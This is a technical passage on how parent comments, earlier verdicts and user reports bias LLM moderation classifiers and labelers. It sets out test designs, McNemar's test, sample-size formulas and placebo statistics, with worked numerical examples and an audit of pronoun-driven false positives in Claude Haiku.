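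The two studies also differed in the items surrounding each one being classified. Pipal and colleagues shuffled their tweets once and kept that order, so most batches contained a mixture, while in the one-sided histories in *AMEL*, 90% of the answers were the same. A site's batches may be closer to either. A random sample of new comments will be mostly harmless, but a queue of reported comments, or all the comments from one angry thread, may be mostly abusive. Pipal and colleagues' tweets were about content moderation as a political issue, and the labels recorded things like topic and stance. Their study therefore supports batching for that kind of coding, but provides little evidence on whether a borderline insult gets the same verdict in every batch.

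### Several questions about one comment

Operators can also make fewer calls by asking several questions about a comment at once, such as whether it is hateful, threatening or spam. In Pipal and colleagues' tests, asking up to ten questions together kept accuracy within 2.2 points of the single-question result for every model except GPT-5-nano. With 25 questions, seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. A four-question prompt of the same length caused no such loss, so the drop came from the number of questions rather than the extra text.

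Smaller models may also become more lenient. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that judging several criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Qwen2.5-3B, the smaller of the two judges, gave more positive verdicts, both correct and incorrect. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

Leakage could occur when an answer the model has already given affects its next one. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested this in 22 open models by fixing the first answer about a subject, such as whether chess is a sport, as "Yes" or "No". Changing that single token shifted the answer to a second question about the same subject. Some shift is reasonable, since answers to related questions should be consistent. But most of the effect depended on one pattern in the model's internal activity that was common to all the topics, from foods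 to social groups. When Armstrong removed that pattern, at most 17% of the effect remained.

The shift did not always go towards the earlier answer. In one model, changing only the general opening instructions reversed how it used that answer. If the same process operates between different comments, which Armstrong did not test, it could help explain why earlier verdicts shift different models in opposite directions. It also means that an operator who rewrites the prompt can't assume an old measurement of leakage still holds.

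### User reports and earlier decisions

A moderation system often has a record that 12 users have reported a comment, or that a moderator has already removed it. Including this record in the prompt gives the classifier other people's opinions of the comment and usually doesn't clarify what the comment means, though it may look harmless because it concerns the target itself.

In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) measured how much feedback shown beside a text affects a model's judgment of it. They tested three models that return a choice or a score without writing any text: Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider. They gave the models jokes, chatbot answers and summaries alongside invented feedback, such as a claim that 80% of earlier readers had preferred one of two texts, and instructed them to judge only the text.

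Every model shifted its judgments towards the feedback on every task. On a 100-point scale, favourable reader feedback raised scores by 3 to 21 points compared with unfavourable feedback, and a previous automated judge's opinion raised them by 1 to 19 points. When the researchers swapped the readers' preference between two humorous texts, Perplexity Decider changed its choice in 40% of pairs. When they repeated the original request, it changed its choice in fewer than one pair in a thousand, so an operator who tested only for consistency would have judged it the safest of the three models.

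Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found a similar effect in general-purpose LLMs. They gave eight models texts labelled as revisions, each with a "prior score" chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4 out of 5. Seven models gave lower scores than they did without this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.7 on average, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. For the models that the researchers examined more closely, the exact prior score made little difference. Being told of an earlier failure seems to have been enough to lower the scores, so replacing a detailed moderation history with a bare "previously removed" may not help.

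The same researchers then tested the model on company data, where it chose a category and a human label gave the right answer. When the model was shown a wrong earlier label, it changed 10% of its correct judgments to match that label and failed to make 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made. The task was not comment moderation, but this is the closest evidence available on showing a model earlier moderator decisions.

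Showing a model the first decision would do the most harm in appeals, because their purpose is to correct that decision. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against removals, 100 of which were wrong. A model that sees only the comments restores 80 of those 100 and mistakenly restores 90 of the other 900, making 110 errors (20 + 90). If showing it the first decision halves both numbers, it restores 40 of the wrongly removed comments and 45 of the others, making 105 errors (60 + 45). Accuracy rises slightly, but half as many wronged users get their comments back.

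User reports are also risky because anyone can file them. The feedback in Agrawal and Mamidi's tests was false, and the models followed it anyway. If moderation models react in the same way, a group could get a harmless comment removed by reporting it often enough. A site can still use the number of reports to decide which comments to check first, while keeping that number out of the prompt. A report that explains a coded insult may help the model understand the comment, and the operator can include that explanation without the number of reports.

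## Testing for leakage by changing the context

To find leakage, a tester changes only the target's context and checks whether the verdict changes. The context can be a user's request, an earlier verdict or a count of reports, but a parent comment is the clearest example.

Overall accuracy can't replace this test. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models that can read images how literally a sentence used an idiom such as "kick the bucket", and told them to judge from the sentence alone. Adding a picture of the right meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and a picture of the wrong meaning changed 19.4%. But agreement with human labels barely moved, from 54.4% without a picture to 53.7% and 54.7% with the two kinds of picture, because new errors and corrections cancelled out.

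Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put thousands of nonsense words in front of exam questions. GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of questions fell by only 2.1 points overall, but on the worst-affected tenth it fell by 26 points, after a correction for chance. The affected questions differed from model to model, so a tester can't reuse one model's list of fragile comments for another.

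*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports the more reassuring result that irrelevant information barely changed the F1 of most LLM safety judges. But F1 is also an overall score, so it could hide the same cancellation.

### Two sets of replies

A classifier that ignores context would pass a test that measures only stability, and *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) notes the same weakness in tests of moral judgment. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether their models respond when a sentence's meaning changes. A moderation test therefore needs an *invariant set* of replies, whose verdicts should stay the same when the context changes, and a *dependent set*, whose verdicts should change.

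1. Collect several hundred harmless replies and as many abusive ones, all of which make sense without their parents. Give each reply three parents: a civil one, an abusive one on the same subject and of similar length, and a civil one from an unrelated thread.
2. Ask five raters to judge each reply alone, and five others to judge it with each parent, so that nobody sees the same reply twice. Keep a reply in the invariant set only if at least four of the five choose the same label in every version.
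3. Build the dependent set from replies whose meaning changes with the parent. Give each one a parent that makes it harmful and another that makes it harmless, and have raters confirm both labels.
4. Run the classifier on every version several times, with one reply per prompt and a new conversation for each call. Use the same instructions and settings as the live system.
5. On the invariant set, compare the flag rates between versions, separately for harmless and abusive replies. On the dependent set, count the replies for which the classifier gets both verdicts right.

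The ratings are the main expense. With 400 harmless and 400 abusive replies, four versions of each, and five raters per version, step 2 takes 16,000 judgments. Using different raters for each version is worth the extra effort, because people who see the same reply twice can guess what the test is about.

The version without a parent comment should keep the same layout as the others, so that only the context changes. The prompt in *ModelCitizens* (2025) does this by writing "NA" where the context would go.

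Each comparison on the invariant set isolates a different cause:

| Versions compared | What a difference in flag rates shows |
|---|---|
| Alone and civil parent | The effect of having any parent |
| Civil parent and unrelated parent | The effect of whether the two comments belong together |
| Civil parent and abusive parent | The effect of the parent's abuse |

Comparing no parent with a civil parent matters because context can change verdicts regardless of what it contains. In the idiom experiment, the right and wrong pictures changed similar numbers of labels, and when a label differed between the two pictures, it moved towards the meaning shown only 37% of the time. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports a similar result for text. The study kept a sentence fixed and asked models to infer a person's gender. Even minimal, uninformative context affected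 every model's answers.

The strict rule in step 2 removes many borderline replies, which are probably the most prone to leakage, as close calls were in *AMEL*. A tester can keep the replies on which raters narrowly agreed and report results for them separately, since their labels are less certain.

The dependent set should include abusive parents that make a reply harmful and abusive parents that make it harmless. If every harmful reading came from an abusive parent and every harmless one from a civil parent, a classifier could get a perfect score by flagging every reply under an abusive parent. "I agree." is harmful when it answers a call to exclude a group, but "You're a sick person." is a rebuke under a crude taunt and an insult under a civil comment. Xenos and colleagues mention another useful reply, "Keep the hell out", which is harmless when the parent asks for the title of a film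 with "hell out" in its name. It would be hostile under an equally civil comment from a family about to move to the area.

### Separating leakage from chance

An LLM can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Suppose a classifier flags a borderline reply half the time, regardless of the parent comment. If a tester runs it ten times with each of two parents, the two flag rates will differ by almost 18 percentage points on average, purely by chance. Averaging over many replies doesn't remove this noise if the tester ignores the direction of each difference, because positive and negative differences then can't cancel.

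Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated how much change to expect from chance. They asked a model each question 20 times without the made-up words, then drew random samples from those 20 answers, treating some as though they had come from prompts with the words. Any difference between the samples had to be due to chance, so they subtracted the average size of that difference from the one they had measured. A moderation tester can do the same by running the classifier repeatedly on the reply alone.

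The number of calls needed depends on the purpose. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used 60 calls per scenario, repeating each of three wordings ten times with the two options in each order. That many calls can show whether a single verdict is unstable. For an average over hundreds of replies, five calls per version may be enough, and the money is usually better spent on testing more replies.

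### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester has an invariant set of 400 harmless and 400 abusive replies, runs the classifier five times on each version, and uses the majority verdict.

| Share flagged | After a civil parent | After an abusive parent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | 5% | 14% |
| Abusive replies | 82% | 71% |
| All replies | 43.5% | 42.5% |

An abusive parent raises the number of harmless replies wrongly flagged from 20 to 56, which is assimilation, and the number of abusive replies missed from 72 to 116, which is contrast. The overall flag rate falls by only one point because the two changes nearly cancel, so that rate alone would hide most of the parent's effect. Accuracy falls from 88.5% to 78.5%, which reveals a problem but not that it consists of two opposite errors.

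The extra wrong flags and extra misses nearly cancel in the flag rate only because the set has equal numbers of harmless and abusive replies. If 17% of replies to abusive comments on a real site were abusive, the same error rates would produce about 75 extra wrong flags and 19 extra misses per 1,000 of those replies.

The percentages don't show how many individual verdicts changed. For that, the tester has to match the two verdicts on each reply:

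| Verdicts on the same reply | Harmless | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged after both parents | 12 | 268 |
| Flagged only after the civil parent | 8 | 60 |
| Flagged only after the abusive parent | 44 | 16 |
| Passed after both parents | 336 | 56 |

The abusive parent comment changed 52 verdicts on the harmless replies, a flip rate of 13%. It turned 44 correct verdicts into wrong flags and removed 8 wrong flags, for a net increase of 36 wrong flags, or nine percentage points. Subtracting one flag rate from the other gives the same nine points, much as the bias score did for earlier verdicts.

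*McNemar's test*, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for comparing classifiers on paired data, uses only the verdicts that changed. If the parent's tone had no effect, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With *b* changes in one direction and *c* in the other, the test computes

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

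For the harmless replies this is 36² / 52 = 24.9, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The exact version of the test calculates the coin-toss probability directly. A split at least as uneven as the harmless replies' 44 to 8 would occur by chance about four times in ten million, and the probability is about the same for the abusive replies' 60 to 16.

The tester must run the test separately on harmless and abusive replies, because pooling them would hide the leakage. The pooled changes split 68 to 60, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

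*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows a common rule and uses the exact version of the test only when fewer than 25 verdicts changed. However, a computer can run the exact version on any number of changed verdicts, and the choice of version sometimes affects the conclusion. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes a comparison of two models on 10,042 questions in which the approximate test gave a significant result (p = 0.049) and the exact test did not (p = 0.054).

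McNemar's test also misses leakage that adds and removes flags in equal numbers. If 26 of the 52 changed harmless replies had gained a flag and 26 had lost one, the test would detect no effect, although 13% of the verdicts would still depend on the parent. The flip rate should therefore be compared with the rate when the same prompts are repeated. If repetition changed only 3% of verdicts, or 12 replies, the new parent would account for most of the 52 changes.

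Suppose the dependent set has 200 replies and the classifier gets both verdicts right on 120 of them (60%). Hiding the parent comment would eliminate leakage on the invariant set, but it would also reduce the 60% to zero, because the classifier would give each reply the same verdict under both parents when the correct verdicts differ. Reporting only the leakage would make hiding the parent look like a perfect fix.

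### How many replies the test needs

The necessary sample depends on the difference the tester wants to detect and on how many verdicts change. Let δ be the difference between the two flag rates and *d* the share of replies whose verdict changes. Rewritten in these terms, Kotawala's formula for the number of replies is

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − δ²) / δ²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For the harmless replies in the example, *d* is 0.13 and δ is 0.09, so *n* is 7.85 × (0.13 − 0.0081) / 0.0081, or about 118. For the abusive replies, *n* is about 115.

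Testing 120 replies of each kind would be enough to detect leakage as large as in the example. Detecting smaller effects takes many more replies. If 8% of verdicts changed and the difference were three percentage points, the tester would need about 690. With 400 replies and 13% of verdicts changing, the test can reliably detect differences of about five points or more. A trial with 100 replies gives a rough value of *d* for planning.

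Standard sample-size calculators can mislead here. Kotawala tried five tools on one example, and three led to an answer of 515 when the correct number was 1,028. The error arises when a user applies the usual correction for paired data to the calculator's figure for one of two separate groups.

The *n* in the formula is the number of replies, not calls. Repeated calls on one reply are not independent pieces of evidence, and neither are replies under the same parent. When Kotawala accounted for similarities between questions on the same subject, the number of pairs of neighbouring ranks on a leaderboard that the data could not separate rose from four to six out of nine. A tester can use each parent only once, or resample whole threads when calculating the margin of error.

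### Controls that help to find the cause

In a *context-only baseline*, the tester keeps the parent comment and replaces the reply with "NA". If the classifier flags many of these placeholders under abusive parents and few under civil ones, the parent's tone alone can make a flag more likely. The test doesn't show whether the effect is as strong when there is a real reply to judge.

Another version of this baseline tests the data instead of the classifier. The tester trains a simple program to predict the gold label from the parent alone, as researchers did with request-only scores for guard models. If the program beats guessing, a classifier can use the base-rate shortcut to gain accuracy on that collection. The program should not beat guessing on the invariant set, because every reply there appears with every kind of parent.

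*Shuffled context* shows whether a benefit depends on having the right context. Nguyen, Treude and Thongtanunam (2026), in *Enhancing Neural Code Representation With Additional Context*, used this control on models that had to identify which project a piece of Java code came from. The context was earlier versions of the code and other code connected with it. For the control, the team gave each piece the context of a randomly chosen piece from another project. The scores are macro-F1, and those for shuffled context are averages of two runs:

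| Model | No context | Own context | Shuffled context |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.670 | 0.781 | 0.480 |
| CodeT5 | 0.657 | 0.798 | 0.656 |

Both models lost the whole benefit, so their gains had not come merely from receiving more text. CodeT5 only fell back to its score without context, but CodeBERT fell far below its own, which suggests that it relied on the wrong context when it should have relied on the code. The size of CodeBERT's drop is uncertain because its two runs gave 0.54 and 0.42 on a test of just 170 pieces of code, but both runs were well below 0.670.

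In moderation, the tester would swap parents between replies. If a classifier's higher recall survives the swap, it didn't come from understanding how the reply relates to its parent. Swapping abusive parents only with other abusive ones, and civil parents only with civil ones, keeps the tone the same and breaks only that relation. The tester should also check that the swap changed the context. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) reports an audit that found an earlier "shuffled" control had left the full set of tests in place for 160 of 378 programming tasks.

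Swapping the order of the two comments, along with their headings, shows whether position affects the verdict. The headings still mark which comment to judge, so the correct answer stays the same. A trained classifier may do badly on the swapped order simply because its training data didn't include it, so this control works best on LLMs that follow written instructions. The tester can also ask for a verdict on the parent instead of the reply. If the classifier passes a civil reply alone but flags both comments when the abusive parent is included, it has probably failed to distinguish the two writers.

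Replacing a whole parent comment changes its subject, wording and tone together, so *editing one feature* is a better way to narrow down the cause. For example, changing "You're an idiot" to "He's an idiot" removes the replier's reason to retaliate, so it can show whether a classifier is less likely to flag a reply that is retaliation.

Yue and Vance show how to make such edits convincing, although they mostly edited the comment being judged rather than its context. They used a fixed rule to replace "you" with "they" in harmless replies from deeper in the threads, and the share that Claude Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. A fixed rule can produce clumsy sentences, so they also had an LLM write natural paraphrases with and without "you". Haiku flagged 26.7% of those with it and 18.1% of those without. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised the rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.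 They relabelled the originals together with the edited versions, in shuffled order, so a change in the model over time could not explain the results.

In another test, the parent comment was visible and both it and the reply said "you". Rewriting both comments lowered Haiku's false-positive rate from 36% to 30% on direct replies to a thread's opening comment. This doesn't show how much of the drop came from editing the parent, which would require a test that edits only the parent.

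### Why explanations are weak evidence

A *saliency map*, which shades each word by its estimated importance to a verdict, can't distinguish leakage from legitimate use of the parent comment. If the darkest words are in the parent, the classifier may have blamed the reply for them, or it may have used them to work out what the reply means. For example, a correct verdict on "A brick is more effective" depends on the chair mentioned in the parent.

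People also misread these maps, so they may draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate one. Jacovi and colleagues found assimilation and contrast between neighbouring words both with random shading and with importance values computed from a real model. The length of a word also affected its ratings.

An LLM can also explain its verdict in words, but it generates the explanation from the same prompt. The explanation may call a reply "hostile" without revealing whose words suggested the hostility. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked three Llama models and a small Ministral model for toxicity verdicts with reasons, then asked them whether each reason was enough to support the verdict. The reasons looked plausible at first, but the follow-up answers were often inconsistent or irrelevant. Newer models may be more consistent,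 but even a consistent explanation can leave out the real cause of the verdict.

Explanations are still useful for choosing what to test. If an explanation attributes an insult in the parent comment to the person who replied, the tester can remove the insult and see whether the flag disappears. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, build a general method on this idea. They change parts of a prompt and check whether the output has a certain property more or less often, because a single different output could be due to chance. They usually replace the words with a row of underscores instead of deleting them, so the prompt still shows that something was there.

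### Parents that spoil the test

A new parent comment can change what the reply means, so a different verdict may be correct. "What a lovely thing to say" is praise under a kind comment and sarcasm under an insult. Anuchitanukul and colleagues examined 250 tweets whose labels had changed in context and found that sarcasm and missing information were among the reasons. Using self-contained replies reduces this risk, and the raters in step 2 should catch most of the remaining cases. However, the invariant set leaves out many typical replies, such as short ones that use "that" or "your point" to refer to the parent, so its leakage rate may not hold for all replies on the site.

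Pairings that could never occur cause a different problem. The classifier may flag a reply about interest rates under an insult about football because it looks like spam. The unrelated parent creates such a mismatch on purpose, but the civil and abusive parents should both fit the reply. To help with this, the tester can write the abusive parent by editing the civil one, and raters can mark any pairing they find implausible. The tester should also compare the parents' lengths, as Nguyen and colleagues did for their shuffled context.

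The last mistake is to skip the ratings and use a public collection whose annotators never saw the parent comments. Their labels can't establish that a reply is context-invariant. Suppose the correct label depends on the parent for 5% of 400 such replies, about the share of labels that changed in CCC. A perfect classifier could then change its label on 20 of them. If all the changes went the same way, the test would show five percentage points of leakage that didn't exist, as much as the smallest real difference it could detect in the worked example.

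## Auditing a labeler across a whole corpus of conversations

Swapping parents is practical for a few hundred replies, but not for a million archived comments. Someone using a classifier to label that many has to leave the threads as they are, but can still check whether its errors depend on a comment's position, such as its depth in the thread or the kind of comment it answers. Yue and Vance developed a way to do this on 1.25 million news comments in about 271,000 threads. They use the word *labeler* for any program or person that assigns the labels. Their results also show how easily an ordinary bias can be mistaken for context leakage.

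### Why researchers need a new labeler

Perspective, the usual labeler for this kind of research, was built by Google's Jigsaw unit and shuts down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers no direct help with switching to another tool.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 50 that used it to measure online discussions. They don't regard Perspective as a gold standard. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a list of changes, and a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic in one collection. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so researchers can compare new labelers with it after the closure.

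Perspective normally scored one comment at a time, so the parent comment could affect the score only if someone pasted it in. Many researchers will now use LLMs, which can easily receive the parent too, so leakage can occur in studies where it couldn't before. The choice of prompt is another risk. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites a replication of 37 annotation tasks in which a few rewordings of the prompt were enough to make any result statistically significant. Hartmann and colleagues recommend publishing the prompt, using open models with fixed versions, and relying on human labels where possible.

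### Three parts of a false trend

As their main example, Yue and Vance test whether toxicity rises as a thread gets deeper. The opening comment has depth 0, a reply to it has depth 1, and so on. They fit a straight line to the labels and report its slope in percentage points per level. By the gold labels, toxicity falls by 0.12 points per level. By Claude Haiku's labels for the same comments, each shown without its parent, toxicity rises by 0.93 points per level. That adds up to 4.7 points over five levels, in a collection where only 7.6% of comments are toxic.

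The error in such a trend has three parts. Let TPR be the labeler's *true-positive rate*, another name for recall, and FPR its false-positive rate. Then

labeler's trend − true trend = (TPR − FPR − 1) × true trend + structured false positives + structured true positives

The first part comes from errors that are equally common at every depth. They shrink a trend but can't reverse it, as long as the labeler flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 8%, a true rise of 1 point per level would appear as a rise of 0.72 points.

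The second part appears when wrong flags are more common at some depths than at others, and the third when the labeler catches a larger share of the toxic comments at some depths than at others. Only these two can create a trend that isn't there. The second part is the sum, over all harmless comments, of the comment's flag (1 or 0) minus the overall FPR, multiplied by the comment's weight in the slope. The weight is the comment's depth minus the average depth, divided by the sum of all the squared differences from that average, so comments far from the average depth count most.

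Yue and Vance give an example. Suppose that 10% of comments at every depth from 0 to 6 are toxic, and that all seven depths are equally common. A labeler catches 80% of the toxic comments at each depth. It wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments at depth 0, 6% at depth 1, and so on up to 11% at depth 6.

- At depth 0 it flags 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.5% of all comments.
- At depth 6 it flags 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 11% = 17.9%.

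The labeler's output shows a rise of 0.9 points per level, although the true trend is flat. The flat trend makes the first part of the error zero, and the third part is zero because the labeler catches the same share of toxic comments at every level. The whole rise comes from structured false positives, yet the labeler's kappa is a respectable 0.58.

The same calculation for real labelers, in points per level, looks like this:

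| Labeler | Errors unrelated to depth | Structured false positives | Structured true positives | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.06 | +0.94 | +0.04 | +1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.08 | +1.27 | +0.05 | +1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.09 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.08 |
| IMSYPP | +0.05 | −0.69 | −0.05 | −0.68 |

About 90% of the error in both Claude models comes from false positives that become more common deeper in a thread. IMSYPP, an older classifier trained on YouTube comments, instead has most of its false positives near the top of threads, so it exaggerates how much toxicity falls with depth.

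### Placebo statistics

A *placebo statistic* measures structured false positives directly. It is a pattern computed only from a labeler's flags on comments that humans call harmless. Every one of those flags is an error by the gold labels, so any trend in them is a trend in the errors. In the small example, the placebo slope is 1 point per level. Harmless comments make up 90% of the total, so the false rise is 0.9 points per level.

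Haiku's placebo slope on the news comments is 1.02 points per level. For comparison, Yue and Vance picked one human rater per comment at random and judged that rater against the majority of the others. The single rater's slope was 0.01.

The human comparison is necessary because "harmless" includes borderline comments that some raters called toxic, and these may cluster in certain places. This clustering matters most when studying whether toxic comments attract toxic replies. Among pairs where both comments are harmless, Haiku is 1.83 times as likely to flag the reply if it flagged the parent. That ratio is closer to the single rater's 1.43 than to the ideal value of 1.

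A moderation team can use the same idea for other positions in a thread. For example, it could compare the classifier's false-positive rate on harmless replies to toxic comments with its rate on harmless replies to civil ones. The team would need human labels for enough replies of both kinds, and a difference would show where the errors occur but not why.

### Why agreement can't reveal the problem

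Researchers usually approve a labeler after checking its kappa on a few hundred comments. Kappa depends on how many errors of each kind the labeler makes, not on where it makes them. In the small example, a second labeler that wrongly flagged 8% of harmless comments at every depth would make the same number of errors and have the same kappa of 0.58, but its labels would show no trend. If a third labeler's rate of wrong flags fell from 11% to 5% with depth, its kappa would also be 0.58, but its labels would show a fall of 0.9 points per level.

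Yue and Vance prove how large or small a trend a labeler can produce at a given kappa and flag rate. The trend is largest when the labeler flags the comments that raise the slope most, and smallest when it flags those that lower it most. On the news comments, a labeler that flags as many comments as the raters do, with a kappa of 0.9, could produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level. That range includes both a steep fall and a steep rise, even though few published labelers reach a kappa of 0.9.

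These are worst cases, and real labelers are unlikely to distribute their errors so unfavorably. In practice, labelers with a higher kappa usually distorted the trend less, and none with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a trend. But kappa was a poor guide to choosing between LLMs. When Yue and Vance made seven LLMs flag as many comments as the raters did, Sonnet had the highest kappa (0.33) and the largest distortion (+0.49). Gemma 3 27B, with a kappa of 0.26, had no significant distortion.

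The textbook correction estimates a labeler's TPR and FPR on a random sample and divides the trend by their difference, which can make the error worse. It fixes the first part of the error but magnifies the other two. Haiku's TPR is 65.1% and its FPR is 18.8%, so the correction divides by about 0.46 and turns a false rise of 0.93 points into one of 2.02. Checking agreement separately at each depth would reveal the problem by showing where the errors are.

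Yue and Vance drew samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments and tested whether toxicity in each one rose significantly with depth, fell significantly or did neither. Haiku's labels gave a different answer from the gold labels in 70% to 100% of the samples.

### How the word "you" can pass for leakage

Haiku's false positives increased with depth, but leakage can't have caused this because Haiku saw each comment alone. Leakage could produce the same pattern in a classifier that sees the whole thread, since a deep reply has more argument above it than an early one.

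Haiku's false positives rise with depth mostly because deeper replies use words like "you" more often. Among harmless comments, 23% of opening comments contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of replies at depth 6 or more. Haiku flags 12% of the harmless comments with no second-person word and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flags 6% and 10%. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of these words, Haiku's false positives fell slightly with depth instead of rising.

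To test whether comments that say "you" are ruder in ways that Haiku detects and the raters missed, the researchers looked only at comments that no rater had called toxic, insulting or offensive in any other way. Haiku's false-positive rate still rose from 8% for comments without a second-person word to 43% for those with four or more.

Comments with the same number of "you"s may also share other features, such as disagreement, so matching them doesn't prove that the word is responsible. Yue and Vance therefore applied their fixed rule for changing "you" to "they" to all 24,116 comments with second-person words in a 5% sample of the articles. Haiku had labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the version with "they". Across the sample, the rewrite reduced the distortion of the depth trend by 67%, from 1.23 to 0.40 points per level. No human raters judged the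 rewritten comments, some of which may really be milder. Even so, the experiment shows that a feature of the target comment caused most of an error that looked like an effect of the thread.

The bias also appeared on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, where Haiku over-flagged comments containing "you" by 3 to 8 percentage points when the prompt used each collection's own definition of abuse. It did not appear in conversations between people and chatbots. On most of these forums the bias was too weak to produce a false rise with depth, so an audit's result on one site may not hold on another. None of the prompts Yue and Vance tried removed the distortion on the news comments.

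### What remained when the labeler saw the parent

Including the parent increased Haiku's distortion among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, although one might expect it to help by showing that "you" is just how people address each other in a reply. Qwen had almost no false rise when it saw comments alone, but a false rise of 0.72 when it also saw the parent.

The replies were identical in both runs, so the parent caused the increase. The context doesn't seem to justify it. In CCC, whose raters saw the parent, the human labels fall by 0.13 points per level, while Haiku's rise by 1.92 when given the same parents. This increase is therefore evidence of leakage, unlike the false rise that was already there.

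Changing the pronouns was also a weaker remedy in this setting. Yue and Vance took the replies in which either comment contained a second-person word and had Haiku label them again with the parent in view:

| Version | Haiku's distortion, points per level | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 1.66 | – |
| "You" changed in the reply | 1.41 | 15% |
| "You" changed in both comments | 1.25 | 25% |

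For Sonnet, changing both comments removed 48%, so something else in the exchange must account for the rest. After the rewrite, Haiku's false-positive rate where both comments had said "you" still rose from 30% on first-level replies to 41% at depth 5 or more.

### When verdicts on parent and reply go together

A labeler's tendency to flag a reply when it has flagged the parent also resembles leakage. Some of these paired flags are correct, because toxic comments attract toxic replies. Yue and Vance designed a *many-rater check* to test whether a labeler's verdicts are linked more closely than the raters' judgments would explain.

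The audit reuses the 38,985 replies with at least 20 raters and groups them by their exact votes. Within each group, it measures how many times as likely the labeler was to flag a reply when it had flagged the parent as when it had not. A ratio of 1 means the two verdicts are unrelated among replies with the same votes.

| Labeler | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Single human rater | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.11 |
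| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.16 |
| Seven older classifiers, at two thresholds each | 1.01 to 1.45 |

The check needs many raters because a few votes measure toxicity only roughly. If the check requires just ten raters per reply, Haiku's ratio is 1.24, partly because replies with equal votes can still differ in how toxic most people would find them. Only 4% of the replies had 20 raters, and the platform didn't choose them at random.

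None of these labelers saw the parent when judging the reply, so leakage can't explain the link between their verdicts on the two, even though a ratio of 1.45 looks like strong assimilation. The link may instead arise because a parent and its reply often share a subject and vocabulary. If a classifier overreacts to the word "corrupt", it will flag a harmless comment about a corrupt mayor and then the harmless reply that repeats the word. Among replies with equal votes, Haiku's flags followed its own verdict on the parent but not the raters' verdict, which suggests that its errors on the two comments have a common cause.

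To establish leakage, an auditor has to label the same replies with and without the parent and compare the verdicts. This works even in a corpus where nobody can write new contexts, because the auditor only has to hide the existing one. For Haiku, the linked verdicts look like assimilation, but showing the parent produced contrast.

Topics can link verdicts in the same way. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, studied short, harmless comments that three older LLMs had flagged. They asked each LLM to imagine who had written the comment and in what situation. The imagined scenes leaned more towards politics, debate and conspiracy than those for comments the LLM had correctly passed. GPT-4 Turbo had a lower false-positive rate than the other two, but its scenes leaned most strongly towards these topics.

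An imagined scene is weak evidence about why a model flagged a comment, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They added a short phrase before each of 5,000 harmless comments, saying that the comment came from a discussion about politics or, for comparison, from one with no stated topic. The political phrase raised the false-positive rate by 0.26 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.60 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.90 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The largest increase, 1.16 points or 58 extra wrong flags, came from mentioning Republicans to GPT-3.5 Turbo. These effects are small, the experiment used only one wording, and all three models are out of date.

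The added phrase is context, so the extra flags are themselves a small amount of leakage. But a model with the same association may also over-flag comments whose own words are political, even when it classifies each one alone. Since a thread usually stays on one subject, those errors would cluster in political threads and look as though the comments had affected each other's verdicts.

Comparing comments within the same thread removes most differences in topic. In the news comments, Haiku distorted the depth trend by 0.68 points per level within threads, compared with 1.05 overall, so differences between threads, including their topics, can't explain most of the distortion.

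### Buying human labels where they matter most

Human labels can settle whether a trend is real, but nobody will pay for 1.25 million of them. Yue and Vance's audit, called Threadsafe, buys labels only for selected comments:

1. Score every comment with the labeler and with some cheap classifiers.
2. Buy human labels for a small pilot sample.
3. Train a simple model on those labels to predict each comment's human label from its scores and its place in the conversation.
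4. Buy more labels in four rounds, retraining the model each time. Favour comments that have a large effect on the trend and whose labels the model finds hard to predict.
5. Estimate the trend from the predictions for all comments, then correct it with the human labels.

The estimate is

Σ *w p* (all comments) + Σ *w* (*Z* − *p*) / *π* (labelled comments)

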